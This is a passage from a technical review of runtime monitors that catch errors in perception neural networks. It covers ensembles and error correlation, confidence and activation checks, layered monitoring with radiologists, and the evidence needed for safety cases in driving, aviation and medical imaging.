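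They then tried to make the networks more independent by penalising each one, during training, for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty on two letter networks lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. In a group of five networks, a strong penalty reduced one network's accuracy to 39%. For a monitor, this loss of accuracy outweighs the added independence, because the monitor raises a false alarm whenever a panel network is wrong and the primary network is right.

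Giving each network a different view worked better. Five networks looked at three-dimensional digits from five angles, and their average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. At least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 99.9%, so all five were wrong together roughly 30 times as often as chance predicts. Each network alone was only 70% to 82% accurate. The experiment used different angles to stand in for different sensors, so it doesn't show how well a real camera and lidar would do.

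A developer cannot just assume that the correlation is low, and proving it takes a lot of data. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, it takes about 27,000 labelled images to show that r is no higher than 0.01, even if it is really zero. That is nearly as many as the 30,000 needed to show directly that both networks are wrong on fewer than one image in 10,000, if no joint errors occur in the test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argued that experiments on conventional software cannot justify assuming independence when the failure rate must be extremely low.

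### Larger networks and different training data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 much larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They paired each with a standard network called ResNet-50, which was right on 76.5% of images, and measured the share D of images that exactly one of the two got right. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, then

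P(both wrong) = (p₁ + p₂ − D) / 2

and the correlation follows from that. It was about 0.76 for a second ResNet-50 with a new random start. The lowest figure among networks of similar accuracy was about 0.37, for one called ALIGN. Its developers had trained it to match pictures from the web with their captions, so both its data and its training goal were different.

The second ResNet-50 was right on about 17% of the images that the first got wrong, and ALIGN was right on about 47%. Comparing each network's labels with the first's would reveal at least these shares of the errors, because two wrong networks can also disagree by choosing different labels out of 1,000. ALIGN's improvement is large, but it was the most different network that the researchers could find at that accuracy, and it was still wrong on more than half of the first ResNet-50's errors.

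A network with a low correlation can still be a poor monitor. Two versions of CLIP, another network that learned from captions, both had a correlation of about 0.40 with ResNet-50. The version with 77% accuracy was right on 46% of ResNet-50's errors. The version with 63% accuracy was right on only 29%, and it was wrong on nearly twice as many of the images that ResNet-50 got right. Counting the errors a panel network would expose and the false alarms it would raise is therefore a better way to choose one than looking for the lowest r.

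Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more varied kinds of program on small photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, which examine an image in small patches, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks and decision-tree programs. Large differences in design therefore seem to make errors less correlated. Language models from different companies had widely correlated errors after the researchers adapted them to the same financial texts.

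### Object detectors

Nagao and Machida (October 2026) measured overlap object by object. For each image, they list every real object and every false detection. A network is wrong about a real object if it misses it, and wrong about a false detection if it reports it. They then define two scores:

- Cov = 1 − (average share of the listed items that all networks get wrong)
- Cer = 1 − (average share of the listed items that at least one network gets wrong)

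Despite the similar name, Cov is not the share of errors that a monitor catches. The two scores set limits for any voting rule:

Cer ≤ reliability after voting ≤ Cov

Voting cannot correct an item that every network gets wrong, so the vote's accuracy can be no higher than the share of items that at least one network gets right. The lower limit is the share that all the networks get right, because a sensible voting rule keeps those answers.

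Nagao and Machida tested this on 2,000 scenes from a driving simulator. In one series of tests, they added different networks that processed the same image. In the other, they used a single network and added cameras up to 60 centimetres to either side of the first.

| Number of networks or cameras | Different networks: Cov | Cer | Different cameras: Cov | Cer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
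| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.886 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

Two different networks did as well on Cov as one network with five cameras. The cameras were close together, so their images were nearly the same, unlike those taken from widely spaced angles in the digit experiment.

All five networks were wrong on the same 4.4% of items. If each had been wrong on 19.4% of items, like the first, and their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.03%.

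Even 4.4% may be too favorable, because Cov can rise when a new network catches no mistakes. Suppose an image contains four objects and the first network misses one, so Cov is 0.75. A second network misses the same object and also reports four that do not exist. The list now has eight items, and both networks are wrong about only one of them, so Cov rises to 0.875 even though the missed object is still undetected.

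The choice of partner network made a large difference. The table below compares pairs of networks. YOLO is a family of fast detectors. The last column is calculated from the published scores and averaged over the two choices of primary network.

| Pair | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Errors on which the other is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 8.7% | 23% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 12.2% | 28% |
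| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 19.3% | 55% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 25.1% | 64% |

Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different designs complement each other better than networks from the same family. This is true of the best pairs, but pairs of a YOLO network and SSD, which is outside the YOLO family, had about the same Cov as pairs within the family. A different name and design are therefore a reason to test a combination, but they do not establish that the networks will complement each other.

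Nagao and Machida recommend choosing the third network that has the lowest Cer when paired with each of the first two. Adding the best third network to FCOS and SSD raised Cov only from 0.929 to 0.947. The advice must also be applied with care, because a network that performs poorly will have a low Cer with any partner.

### What a disagreement alarm would do

These scores describe how well a vote could work, but they also set limits for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the networks disagree. Every item falls into one of three groups:

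- All networks are right (a share equal to Cer), so the monitor is silent.
- Some are right and some are wrong (Cov − Cer), so it raises an alarm.
- All are wrong (1 − Cov). It is silent if they make the same error, and raises an alarm if they make different ones.

With the five detectors, the shares are 62.8%, 32.8% and 4.4%. The monitor would raise an alarm on 33% to 37% of items and miss errors on at most 4.4%. With only the first two detectors, it would raise an alarm on 18% to 28% of items and miss errors on at most 9.6%. Adding three networks roughly halves the maximum share of missed errors, but it leads to alarms on about a third of all items, which is too many for a car to stop each time.

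A monitor that compares several networks can catch an error even when every network is wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. For example, one network might label a cyclist as a pedestrian while another labels the same cyclist as a motorcycle. But if every network misses the cyclist, there is no disagreement to detect. Missed objects are therefore the errors least likely to differ between networks, although they matter most on the road.

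Where several wrong answers are possible, the earlier formula for coverage needs another factor. Let s be the share of joint errors in which both networks give the same wrong answer. Then

coverage = 1 − s × [p + r(1 − p)]

If s is 1, this is the yes-or-no case, and coverage is 40% when p is 1% and r is 0.6. A smaller s raises coverage, but s may not be much below 1. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With s = 0.87 and the same p and r, coverage rises only to 47%.

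The legal test also shows that a majority vote may miss many correct answers that individual models give. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority's answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 were right on only 31% of the questions, so accepting an answer only when every model agreed would have rejected most of the best model's correct answers.

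### Which differences help most

The table compares the measured correlations. The ImageNet and object-detector figures are calculated from published error rates or scores, and the detector figures assume that both networks in a pair make errors equally often.

| What differs between the networks | Error correlation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.76 | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
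| Training settings | 0.70 to 0.77 | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Design, image classifiers | 0.60 to 0.71 | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Design, object detectors from different families | 0.20 to 0.64 | Nagao and Machida |
| Training goal, same images | 0.65 to 0.66 | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Separate images from one collection | 0.57 to 0.66 | Gottschalk and colleagues |
| Another image collection, often with another training goal | 0.37 to 0.65 | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
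| Viewing angle | 0.25 | Gottschalk and colleagues |

The experiments used different tasks and networks with different error rates, so small gaps between rows are much less informative than large ones. Retraining a network from a new random start is the easiest way to build a panel, but the resulting networks share most of their errors. Using a different network design helps, though how much is hard to predict. Among the image classifiers, errors were least correlated when the networks had different training data or received different inputs.

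Nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate between networks that do different tasks, but the body-part detector that Schwaiger and colleagues tested belongs among the better options on the list. It exposed missed people far more often than a second person detector did, perhaps partly because it had to learn from different labels.

This suggests that a hospital would do better with a panel of networks trained on another region's scans, with diagnoses from other radiologists, than with five designs trained on one public collection. The hospital would still have to check that the panel is accurate on its own patients. A car maker would gain more from radar or lidar than from another network that processes the same camera image.

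### Shared labels and missing evidence

Networks with different designs can still make the same errors if they all learned from the same labels. Suppose the people who label a driving collection are told to skip any pedestrian who is more than half hidden. Every network that learns from those labels will tend to ignore such pedestrians, so θ is close to 1 for these images. The test set will probably not reveal the problem, because its labels follow the same instructions and missing these pedestrians counts as correct.

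*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate checks used the same table of status codes. When the table was wrong, both checks were wrong in the same way, and no input could have made them disagree about a code. The errors were found only when someone went back to the catalogue's own definitions. Networks trained on the same labels have more room to differ, because each can learn the labels imperfectly, but nothing in the labels would lead them to disagree about a consistent labelling error.

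Other errors are common to all networks because the input lacks the necessary evidence. If a van completely hides a child, no network can find the child in that image. A haemorrhage may be too small to show up on a scan. Adding networks cannot supply the missing information, but a second camera position, a later image or another kind of sensor might.

Together, these cases cap what a panel can achieve. If h is the share of inputs on which every network that engineers might add would give the primary network's wrong answer, then

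highest possible coverage = 1 − h / p

With p = 1% and h = 0.2%, even a panel of unlimited size can catch at most 80% of the errors. If the developers improve the primary network by removing only errors that the panel could have caught, p falls towards 0.2% and the share of errors that the panel can catch falls towards zero. A panel that was worth using with an early version of a product may therefore add almost nothing to a later one.

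People who check a network can also make the same mistakes it does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the independence of a person and a network needs to be measured, like that of any other pair.

To estimate h, developers need answers from a source other than the networks' training labels. A hospital can use later scans or what surgeons found, and a car maker can use lidar measurements or labels from a new team given different instructions. The sample must include inputs on which all the networks agreed, because every error that counts towards h occurs on one of those inputs.

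## Per-input checks without a second network

A panel needs labelled data to train several extra networks and enough computing power to run them all on every input. Other checks need less of both because they use what the system already has: readings from other sensors, the image itself, the primary network's confidence score, or the numbers inside that network.

### Rules for the operating domain

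The simplest check tests whether the machine is inside its operating domain. Dario and colleagues built one for a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Satellite positioning and motion sensors would supply the aircraft's position and orientation, and the software compares these values with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side.

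This check needs no access to the network, and engineers can verify its few rules by ordinary methods. But it cannot detect errors that happen inside the limits, or test a condition that nobody measures. The runway system's operating domain also excluded fog and rain, but the monitor could not apply that rule because the image collection contained no weather records.

Even where such records exist, they may predict errors poorly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) used the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur of driving images to predict whether an object detector would miss something. Two standard prediction methods did no better than a monitor that raised alarms at random. The paper's own method, which produces readable rules, gave few false alarms but caught few errors. This is not surprising, because a detector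 may find one pedestrian and miss another on the same street in the same light.

### Image statistics

A second kind of check looks for images that differ from the training set. Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, colour strength, variation in pixel values and number of edges. They recorded how each measurement was distributed over the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the four measurements falls outside its limits.

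This check needs the training images, or at least their statistics, but not the network. Like any detector of unfamiliar inputs, it misses errors on ordinary-looking images and rejects unusual ones that the network handles well. Each added statistic increases the number of false alarms. If the limits cut off 1% of the training images at each end of four ranges, up to 8% of familiar images will trigger an alarm.

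### The network's own confidence

A classifier first calculates a raw score z for each class. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The monitor takes the largest probability, here 67%, as the confidence and rejects the answer if the confidence is below a threshold. A common variant uses the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes.

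This check takes almost no computation, but it needs the network's probabilities, which may not be available in a closed product. It also cannot find an object that a detector has missed, because the detector scores only the boxes it draws.

Choosing the threshold requires labelled images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) wanted at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong. He tried many thresholds on 1,000 labelled images and calculated a plausible upper limit on the true error rate for each. He then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping this limit below 5%.

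The upper limit has to allow for the number of thresholds tried, since one may look good by luck. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size. With that many combinations, a threshold must accept at least 171 images without error to meet the 5% target, compared with 59 for a single combination. With only 250 labelled images, some methods could not meet the target at any threshold.

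On 10,000 new photographs, of which the network got 7.1% wrong, the entropy check accepted 84.8%, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. The check caught about 75% of the errors but also rejected correct answers on about 10% of all images, so about a third of the rejected answers were actually wrong. This is a good result for a check that adds very little computation. However, the study used one small network, and the 5% guarantee holds only if future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

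Rounding can spoil the method. Very confident networks produce probabilities such as 0.99999999, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1, so the monitor cannot rank these answers by certainty. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this lowered one network's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Calculating with 64-bit numbers largely fixes the problem.

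More precise numbers do not help with errors that the network makes confidently. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain part of the reason. One network they studied represents each image as 768 internal numbers before it calculates the class scores. For any given image, a small change to those numbers leaves the confidence almost the same unless the change has a component in one particular direction. The network can therefore be equally confident about two images even if the internal numbers are typical for one and very unusual for the other.

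### Records of internal activity

A monitor can look at that internal description directly. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed an early method, which works as follows:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, they record which neurons (the network's small calculating units) in a late layer are on and which are off.
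3. They store these patterns separately for each class.
4. In use, the monitor compares the new image's pattern with those stored for the class that the network chose.
5. It raises an alarm if every stored pattern differs from the new one in more than a set number of neurons.

The number of differences allowed controls how strict the monitor is. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns. If the monitor allows two differences, it also accepts the 820 patterns that differ from a stored pattern in one or two neurons. The researchers tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and misreads 1.19% of them. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

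| Differences tolerated | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were real | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm proves that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. That is true, but an unfamiliar pattern is weak evidence of an error. Even at the most tolerant setting, the network's answer was correct in about two thirds of the alarms.

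On-off patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responds. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proposed a method that, according to Rahman and colleagues, records the range of values a layer produces during training. In the version called *box abstraction*, engineers group training images with similar activations and store each neuron's lowest and highest values for each group. Each group's ranges form a "box", and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input's activations lie outside every box. Engineers use several small boxes because a large one also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training.

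All of these methods need access to the inside of the network and usually to its training data. They also cannot detect an error that produces the same kind of activity as a correct answer, such as when the network classifies a dog as a cat and its activity is typical for a cat.

A network's internal activity is generally a weaker sign of error than its confidence. In Gogulapati's test, the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average for the image's class detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.92 for confidence. Combining the distance with confidence and entropy gave 0.88, which is worse than confidence alone.

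Shin and Kim found a way to make it useful to combine the confidence score with a distance from the training images. They first remove the directions in which the training images vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and the confidence score already reflects them. They then measure how far the remaining part of a new image lies from that of correctly classified training images of the same class. Adding this distance to the confidence score matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual images. The gains were small, with the average AUROC rising from 0.832 to 0.841 for one of the weaker networks and from 0.854 to 0.855 for a stronger one.

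### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three of these checks together. Their primary network was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. They trained it on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They counted an image as correct only if the detector drew a box whose IoU with the true box was at least 0.7 and drew no false boxes.

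The domain rules came first, then the four image statistics, and either could reject an image before the detector processed it. The third monitor used box abstraction on the detector's last internal layer. The abstraction enclosed the activations for every correct detection on the training images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct but rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
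|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Domain rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The middle three columns are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them. Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. With all three monitors, it was wrong without an alarm on 10.5%, so the monitors caught about half of the errors. They also rejected images that the detector got right or would have got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. In total, they rejected 40.8% of images, and only about one rejection in four was a real error.

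The detector was wrong on 20.2% of images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about one in five rejections would be a real error. For the domain rules and the image statistics, the shares were 22% and 21%, close enough to the random rate that the difference could be luck. Only the activation monitor clearly did better, with a share nearly twice the random rate.

Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors working together catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random would rarely reject the same ones, so their combined total would be at least as close to the sum.

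In this test, the detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the domain limits and 20% of those inside, so enforcing the rules did little to reduce errors. The researchers consider that the rules reject too many images for a safety-critical system.

### The same monitors on damaged images

In a second experiment, they added noise, fog, blur and extra brightness to the test images at three severity levels. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the domain rules could not detect these changes. The table shows some of the results. The shares of errors caught are calculated from the published figures.

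| Damage | Detector wrong | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct but rejected | Activations: errors caught | Activations: correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20% | 15.0% | 20% | 6.6% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 100% | 67.9% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 18.4% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 37% | 31.1% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 96% | 66.6% | 27% | 9.0% |
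| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 13.4% | 16% | 10.8% |

Under heavy noise, the monitor based on image statistics caught every error because it rejected every image. That is sensible when the detector is wrong four times out of five. Under light noise, it again rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of the images. This kind of monitor in effect turns the system off when the camera picture looks wrong, but does not pick out the images on which the network fails.

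The switch also depends on the choice of statistics. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected about 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged images. The blur presumably left all four statistics within their usual ranges.

Under heavy noise, the activation monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Only 36% of its alarms were correct, whereas random alarms would have been correct about 82% of the time, because the detector was wrong on 82% of the images. A likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind the boxes the detector draws, so it may have nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. Like a confidence score, a monitor that checks only reported objects is poorly suited to finding missed ones.

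### Comparisons with several networks

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often rank the network's answers from most to least trusted. They calculate the error rate among the accepted answers at every possible threshold and average the results. This average is called the AURC, and lower is better.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the softmax confidence score of image classifiers with various published methods on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They tested familiar images, damaged images and images of new kinds, and no published method beat the softmax score across the full range of tests. Methods that look for unfamiliar inputs did best only when the new images showed something completely different, such as house numbers given to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

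Jaeger and colleagues tested *dropout* instead of separately trained networks. This method requires training only one network, which processes the image many times with a random selection of its neurons switched off each time. Averaging 50 such passes often helped a little, but for one network on an altered set of tissue samples, it made the results much worse, raising the AURC from 0.06 to 0.30.

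More recent findings are broadly similar. For example, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than the basic ones. It also reports that no single score was best across a set of medical image classification tasks under changed conditions.

Separately trained networks have some advantage over a single network. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a group of them was more accurate, better calibrated and better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive imitation whose members share most of their parameters, behaved more like a single network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that several networks also ranked answers better for deciding which to accept. Rescaling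 one network's confidence scores made them more accurate but did not improve the ranking.

A single network may provide part of this advantage if developers train it differently. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes a network that represents several expert opinions internally and processes each image once. On a standard set of small photographs, it scored 99.2 out of 100 for detecting errors, against 99.3 for five separate networks. It scored 91.6 for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, against 84.8 for the five. Developers would have to build the primary network this way from the start.

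Several networks have a much clearer advantage in outlining an organ or tumour. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, the best signal was agreement within an ensemble of five networks. Agreement between repeated dropout passes of one network came a close second. The average confidence over all pixels was clearly better than a random ranking on only two of the sets of scans. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, using agreement instead of average confidence improved the AURC by more than 0.1, which means that the accepted outlines had a Dice score about 0.1 higher on average.

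The task explains much of the difference. A classifier gives one confidence score per image, whereas an outline comes with a score for every pixel, and the monitor has to condense these into one number. Networks are usually unsure about pixels along an edge, so a simple average makes large objects look less reliable than small ones. Better methods of condensing the scores narrowed the gap on most sets of scans, but the methods that needed training failed on the prostate scans, which had few training examples.

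In the same benchmark, a monitor that measured how far a scan's activations were from those in training was the best on most sets at recognising unfamiliar scans, but not at the more relevant task of finding bad outlines. Checking whether networks agreed could also miss errors. On one kidney scan, all five networks marked the same tissue outside the kidneys, so their agreement gave no warning.

A newer study suggests that the advantage of using several networks depends on the scans. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, compared three networks with one at outlining brain tumours. On familiar scans, using three raised the AUROC for finding wrong pixels by less than 0.01. When the researchers degraded the scans, disagreement between the three networks rose by 23% under severe uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur. The single network's uncertainty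 rose by only about 5% under the uneven brightness, even though its outlines got worse.

Disagreement is therefore the more promising signal of a change in the scanner. But a larger percentage rise does not guarantee a better alarm, because the usual variation between patients may also be larger. Shet and colleagues did not measure how many bad outlines either signal would detect at a given false-alarm rate. As the damage increased, disagreement also became worse at showing which pixels were wrong.

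Each group in the two outlining studies consisted of the same network trained from different random starts, and networks trained this way share most of their errors. A panel of networks trained on different data might therefore beat confidence by more than these comparisons suggest, but none of them tested such a panel.

### What each check costs to run

A confidence check adds no computing if the developer already calculates confidence. The combined method of Shin and Kim adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and stores about 0.6 gigabytes of training records. Five networks the same size as the primary one add roughly five times its computing to every input. Each network in the brain-tumour study took about 29 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre processor, so training five would take about 145 hours.

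The extra computing at run time is a minor expense for a hospital that reads a few dozen head scans a week, but it may be too slow or use too much power for a car that processes many images a second. Dropout avoids the training of several networks but does not reduce this computing, because ten passes through one network take about as much as one pass through each of ten networks.

A developer should therefore start with confidence for a classification task and add networks only if they catch enough more errors on its own data to be worth adding. For outlining, the case for several networks is stronger from the start. A hospital with a closed product can still use domain rules and image statistics to reject the wrong type of scan or a badly degraded one. It needs a radiologist or an outside panel to question a negative result on a clear, ordinary-looking scan.

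## Combining monitors and showing that they suffice

Most systems need more than one monitor because each kind misses some failures, and their owners need to know which failures each monitor would detect. A panel of networks can flag a doubtful scan, but it cannot detect that a hospital's radiologists have stopped checking. A stopping-distance check can keep a car from hitting a wall, but it does not apply to medical diagnosis.

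The table compares the main kinds of monitor. Each cell shows whether the monitor can detect the failure, how soon, and why. (M) marks answers based on at least one experiment, and (R) marks answers based on reasoning. "Single-network checks" are domain rules, image statistics, confidence scores and records of internal activity.

| Failure | Person | Whole-system check | Tracking many cases | Panel | Single-network checks |
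|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | Yes, in seconds, if the damage is visible (R) | Not through the same sensor: a sound braking rule failed in fog (M) | Yes, over weeks: one test flagged 97% of the alterations tried (M) | Partly, at once: disagreement rose with blur (M) | At once for noise, but not for some blur (M) |
| Unfamiliar object | Usually, in seconds, if attentive: people know more kinds of object (R) | Yes, at once, if a separate sensor measures it: no label needed (R) | Only once it is common: a test detected COVID-19 X-rays late (M) | Partly, at once: networks often guess differently (M) | Poorly: confidence checks accepted over 60% (M) |
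| Subtle error on a familiar input | Partly, at once: readers found 39% of the cancers an AI missed (M) | Only if the machine's movement becomes unsafe (R) | Not the single case; a higher error rate shows after months (R) | Partly, at once: Stanford's caught 77%, with many false alarms (M) | Partly, at once: confidence caught 75% in one test (M) |
| Slow drift | Rarely: each case looks normal (R) | Only when the machine nears a safety limit (R) | Yes, over weeks or months: one test needed thousands of X-rays (M) | Only if someone tracks the rate of agreement (R) | Only when inputs leave the training range (R) |
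| Wrong labels in training | Yes, at once, if the person knows better than the labellers (R) | Yes, at once, if it uses measurements instead of labels (R) | Only against another source of answers, often months later (R) | No, if its networks learned the same labels (R) | No: confidence and activity look normal (R) |
| Bad plan from correct perception | Sometimes, but often with only seconds to act (R) | Yes, in a fraction of a second: the safety proof covers any plan (R) | Only after incidents (R) | No, if it checks only perception (R) | No: the image and the detections are normal (R) |
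| Inattentive supervisor | A second person may notice, in seconds (R) | A cabin camera can, in seconds, from where the eyes point (R) | Yes, over weeks, from recorded responses (R) | No: it processes only the input (R) | No, for the same reason (R) |

Only 11 of the 35 answers are based on measurements, and none of those is in the last three rows. Researchers can blur an image in seconds, but wrong labels are hard to study because the test labels usually contain the same mistakes. The measurements also come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

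An attentive person, a whole-system check with its own sensor and a record of incidents would together cover every row at least in part for a car. A hospital has a harder problem because the whole-system column is nearly empty for a tool that only reads scans. To check individual cases, it has to rely on radiologists and a panel, and both can miss the same subtle errors.

### When two layers miss the same error

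The chance that two monitors both miss an error is

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂|₁

where m₁ is the share of errors that the first monitor misses, and m₂|₁ is the share *of those missed errors* that the second also misses. A common mistake is to use the second monitor's ordinary miss rate instead. That is correct only if the two monitors miss errors independently.

The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed errors nearly independently of one another. The domain rules missed 77% of the detector's errors. The image statistics missed 80% of all errors, and 81% of those that the domain rules had missed. The activation monitor missed 80% of all errors, and 83% of those that both other monitors had missed. Together the three missed 52% of all errors, and they would have missed 49% if they had been fully independent.

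Unlike these monitors, a person can see the first layer's output. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 10,000 scans. An automatic monitor flags 80 of them and shows a green light for the other 20. A radiologist corrects every flagged error. Without the monitor, she would notice 60 of the 100. The number of errors that both miss depends on how she handles the 20 wrong scans with a green light.

| The 20 errors with a green light | Share she misses | Errors that get past both |
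|---|---|---|
| She notices them as often as any others | 40% | 8 |
| They are also harder for people to see | 60% | 12 |
| They are harder, and the green light makes her check less | 90% | 18 |

A hospital that multiplied the two ordinary miss rates would expect 8 errors but get 18. The monitor alone would let through 20, so in the last case the radiologist catches only two more by checking green scans.

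These numbers are invented, but such a drop is plausible. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, when the AI left a cancer unmarked, readers missed it about twice as often as they had without the AI. Nobody has measured whether an all-clear from a separate monitor has the same effect.

A weak monitor can even do harm. If it flagged only half of the errors and the radiologist missed 90% of the rest, 45 errors would get through, five more than without it. A hospital should therefore test the radiologist and monitor together, on errors that the monitor is known to miss, before it shows anyone a green light.

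### The order of checks and where their information comes from

In the example, the green light accounts for six of the 18 errors, which is the difference between the last two rows. Having the radiologist record her finding before she sees the monitor's verdict could prevent those six, but Pesapane's experiment suggests that this is not enough, because many readers gave up a correct answer once they saw the AI's wrong one. A stricter rule would let the monitor's verdict add a check but never cancel one. If the radiologist had recorded a suspicion, a colleague would decide the case even if the monitor showed a green light. The colleague would therefore have more cases to review.

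This does not work for a safety driver, who has no chance to record an opinion. One option is to test attention directly. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners find. A hospital could do the same with old scans that its AI got wrong, which would give it a current measurement of m₂|₁ instead of an assumed value. In a car, such tests are safe only on a closed track.

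Order matters much less between automatic monitors. If each monitor judges the input separately and any of them can reject it, the same images get through in any order. Dario and colleagues argue for removing damaged images before the activation monitor runs, because it is unreliable on them. With separate monitors, the main benefits of starting with checks that need little computing are that this saves computing overall and lets engineers tune the later monitor on the kind of images it will receive.

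Ordering the layers does not help catch errors that are hard for every layer to detect. As with a panel, the remedy is separate information, such as the patient's symptoms or a later scan.

Combining monitors can also reduce false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends monitoring both the network and the whole machine, then combining the results. If a car's network mislabels an object but the car's behaviour is unaffected, the system can ignore the alarm. If the behaviour is at risk, the system switches to a simpler controller. Engineers can use either kind of event to improve the next version.

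In this arrangement, ignoring an alarm is safe only if the whole-system check gets its data from somewhere other than the network being monitored. Otherwise, when the network misses a pedestrian, the car's behaviour looks harmless and the system dismisses a correct alarm.

### The evidence a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If the argument relies on a monitor, the evidence must also cover the monitor.

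Showing that a monitor suffices requires test data that nobody has used to train the primary network, train the monitor or choose the threshold. The data must also include enough inputs that the primary network gets wrong, because coverage is the share of those errors that the monitor catches. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the safety case allows one undetected error per 10,000 inputs. The monitor must then catch 99% of the errors. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch 299 errors out of 299, or 472 out of 473. At an error rate of 1%, finding 299 errors takes about 30,000 labelled inputs.

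A single coverage figure can mislead even when the test is large. Suppose 90% of the errors in a test come from degraded images, of which the monitor catches 98%, and the rest are subtle errors, of which it catches 18%. Overall coverage is 90%. If degraded images cause only 30% of the errors on real roads, coverage there will be 42%.

Bensalem and colleagues express the general point in a formula for the network's error rate:

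error rate = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × (probability that x occurs in use)

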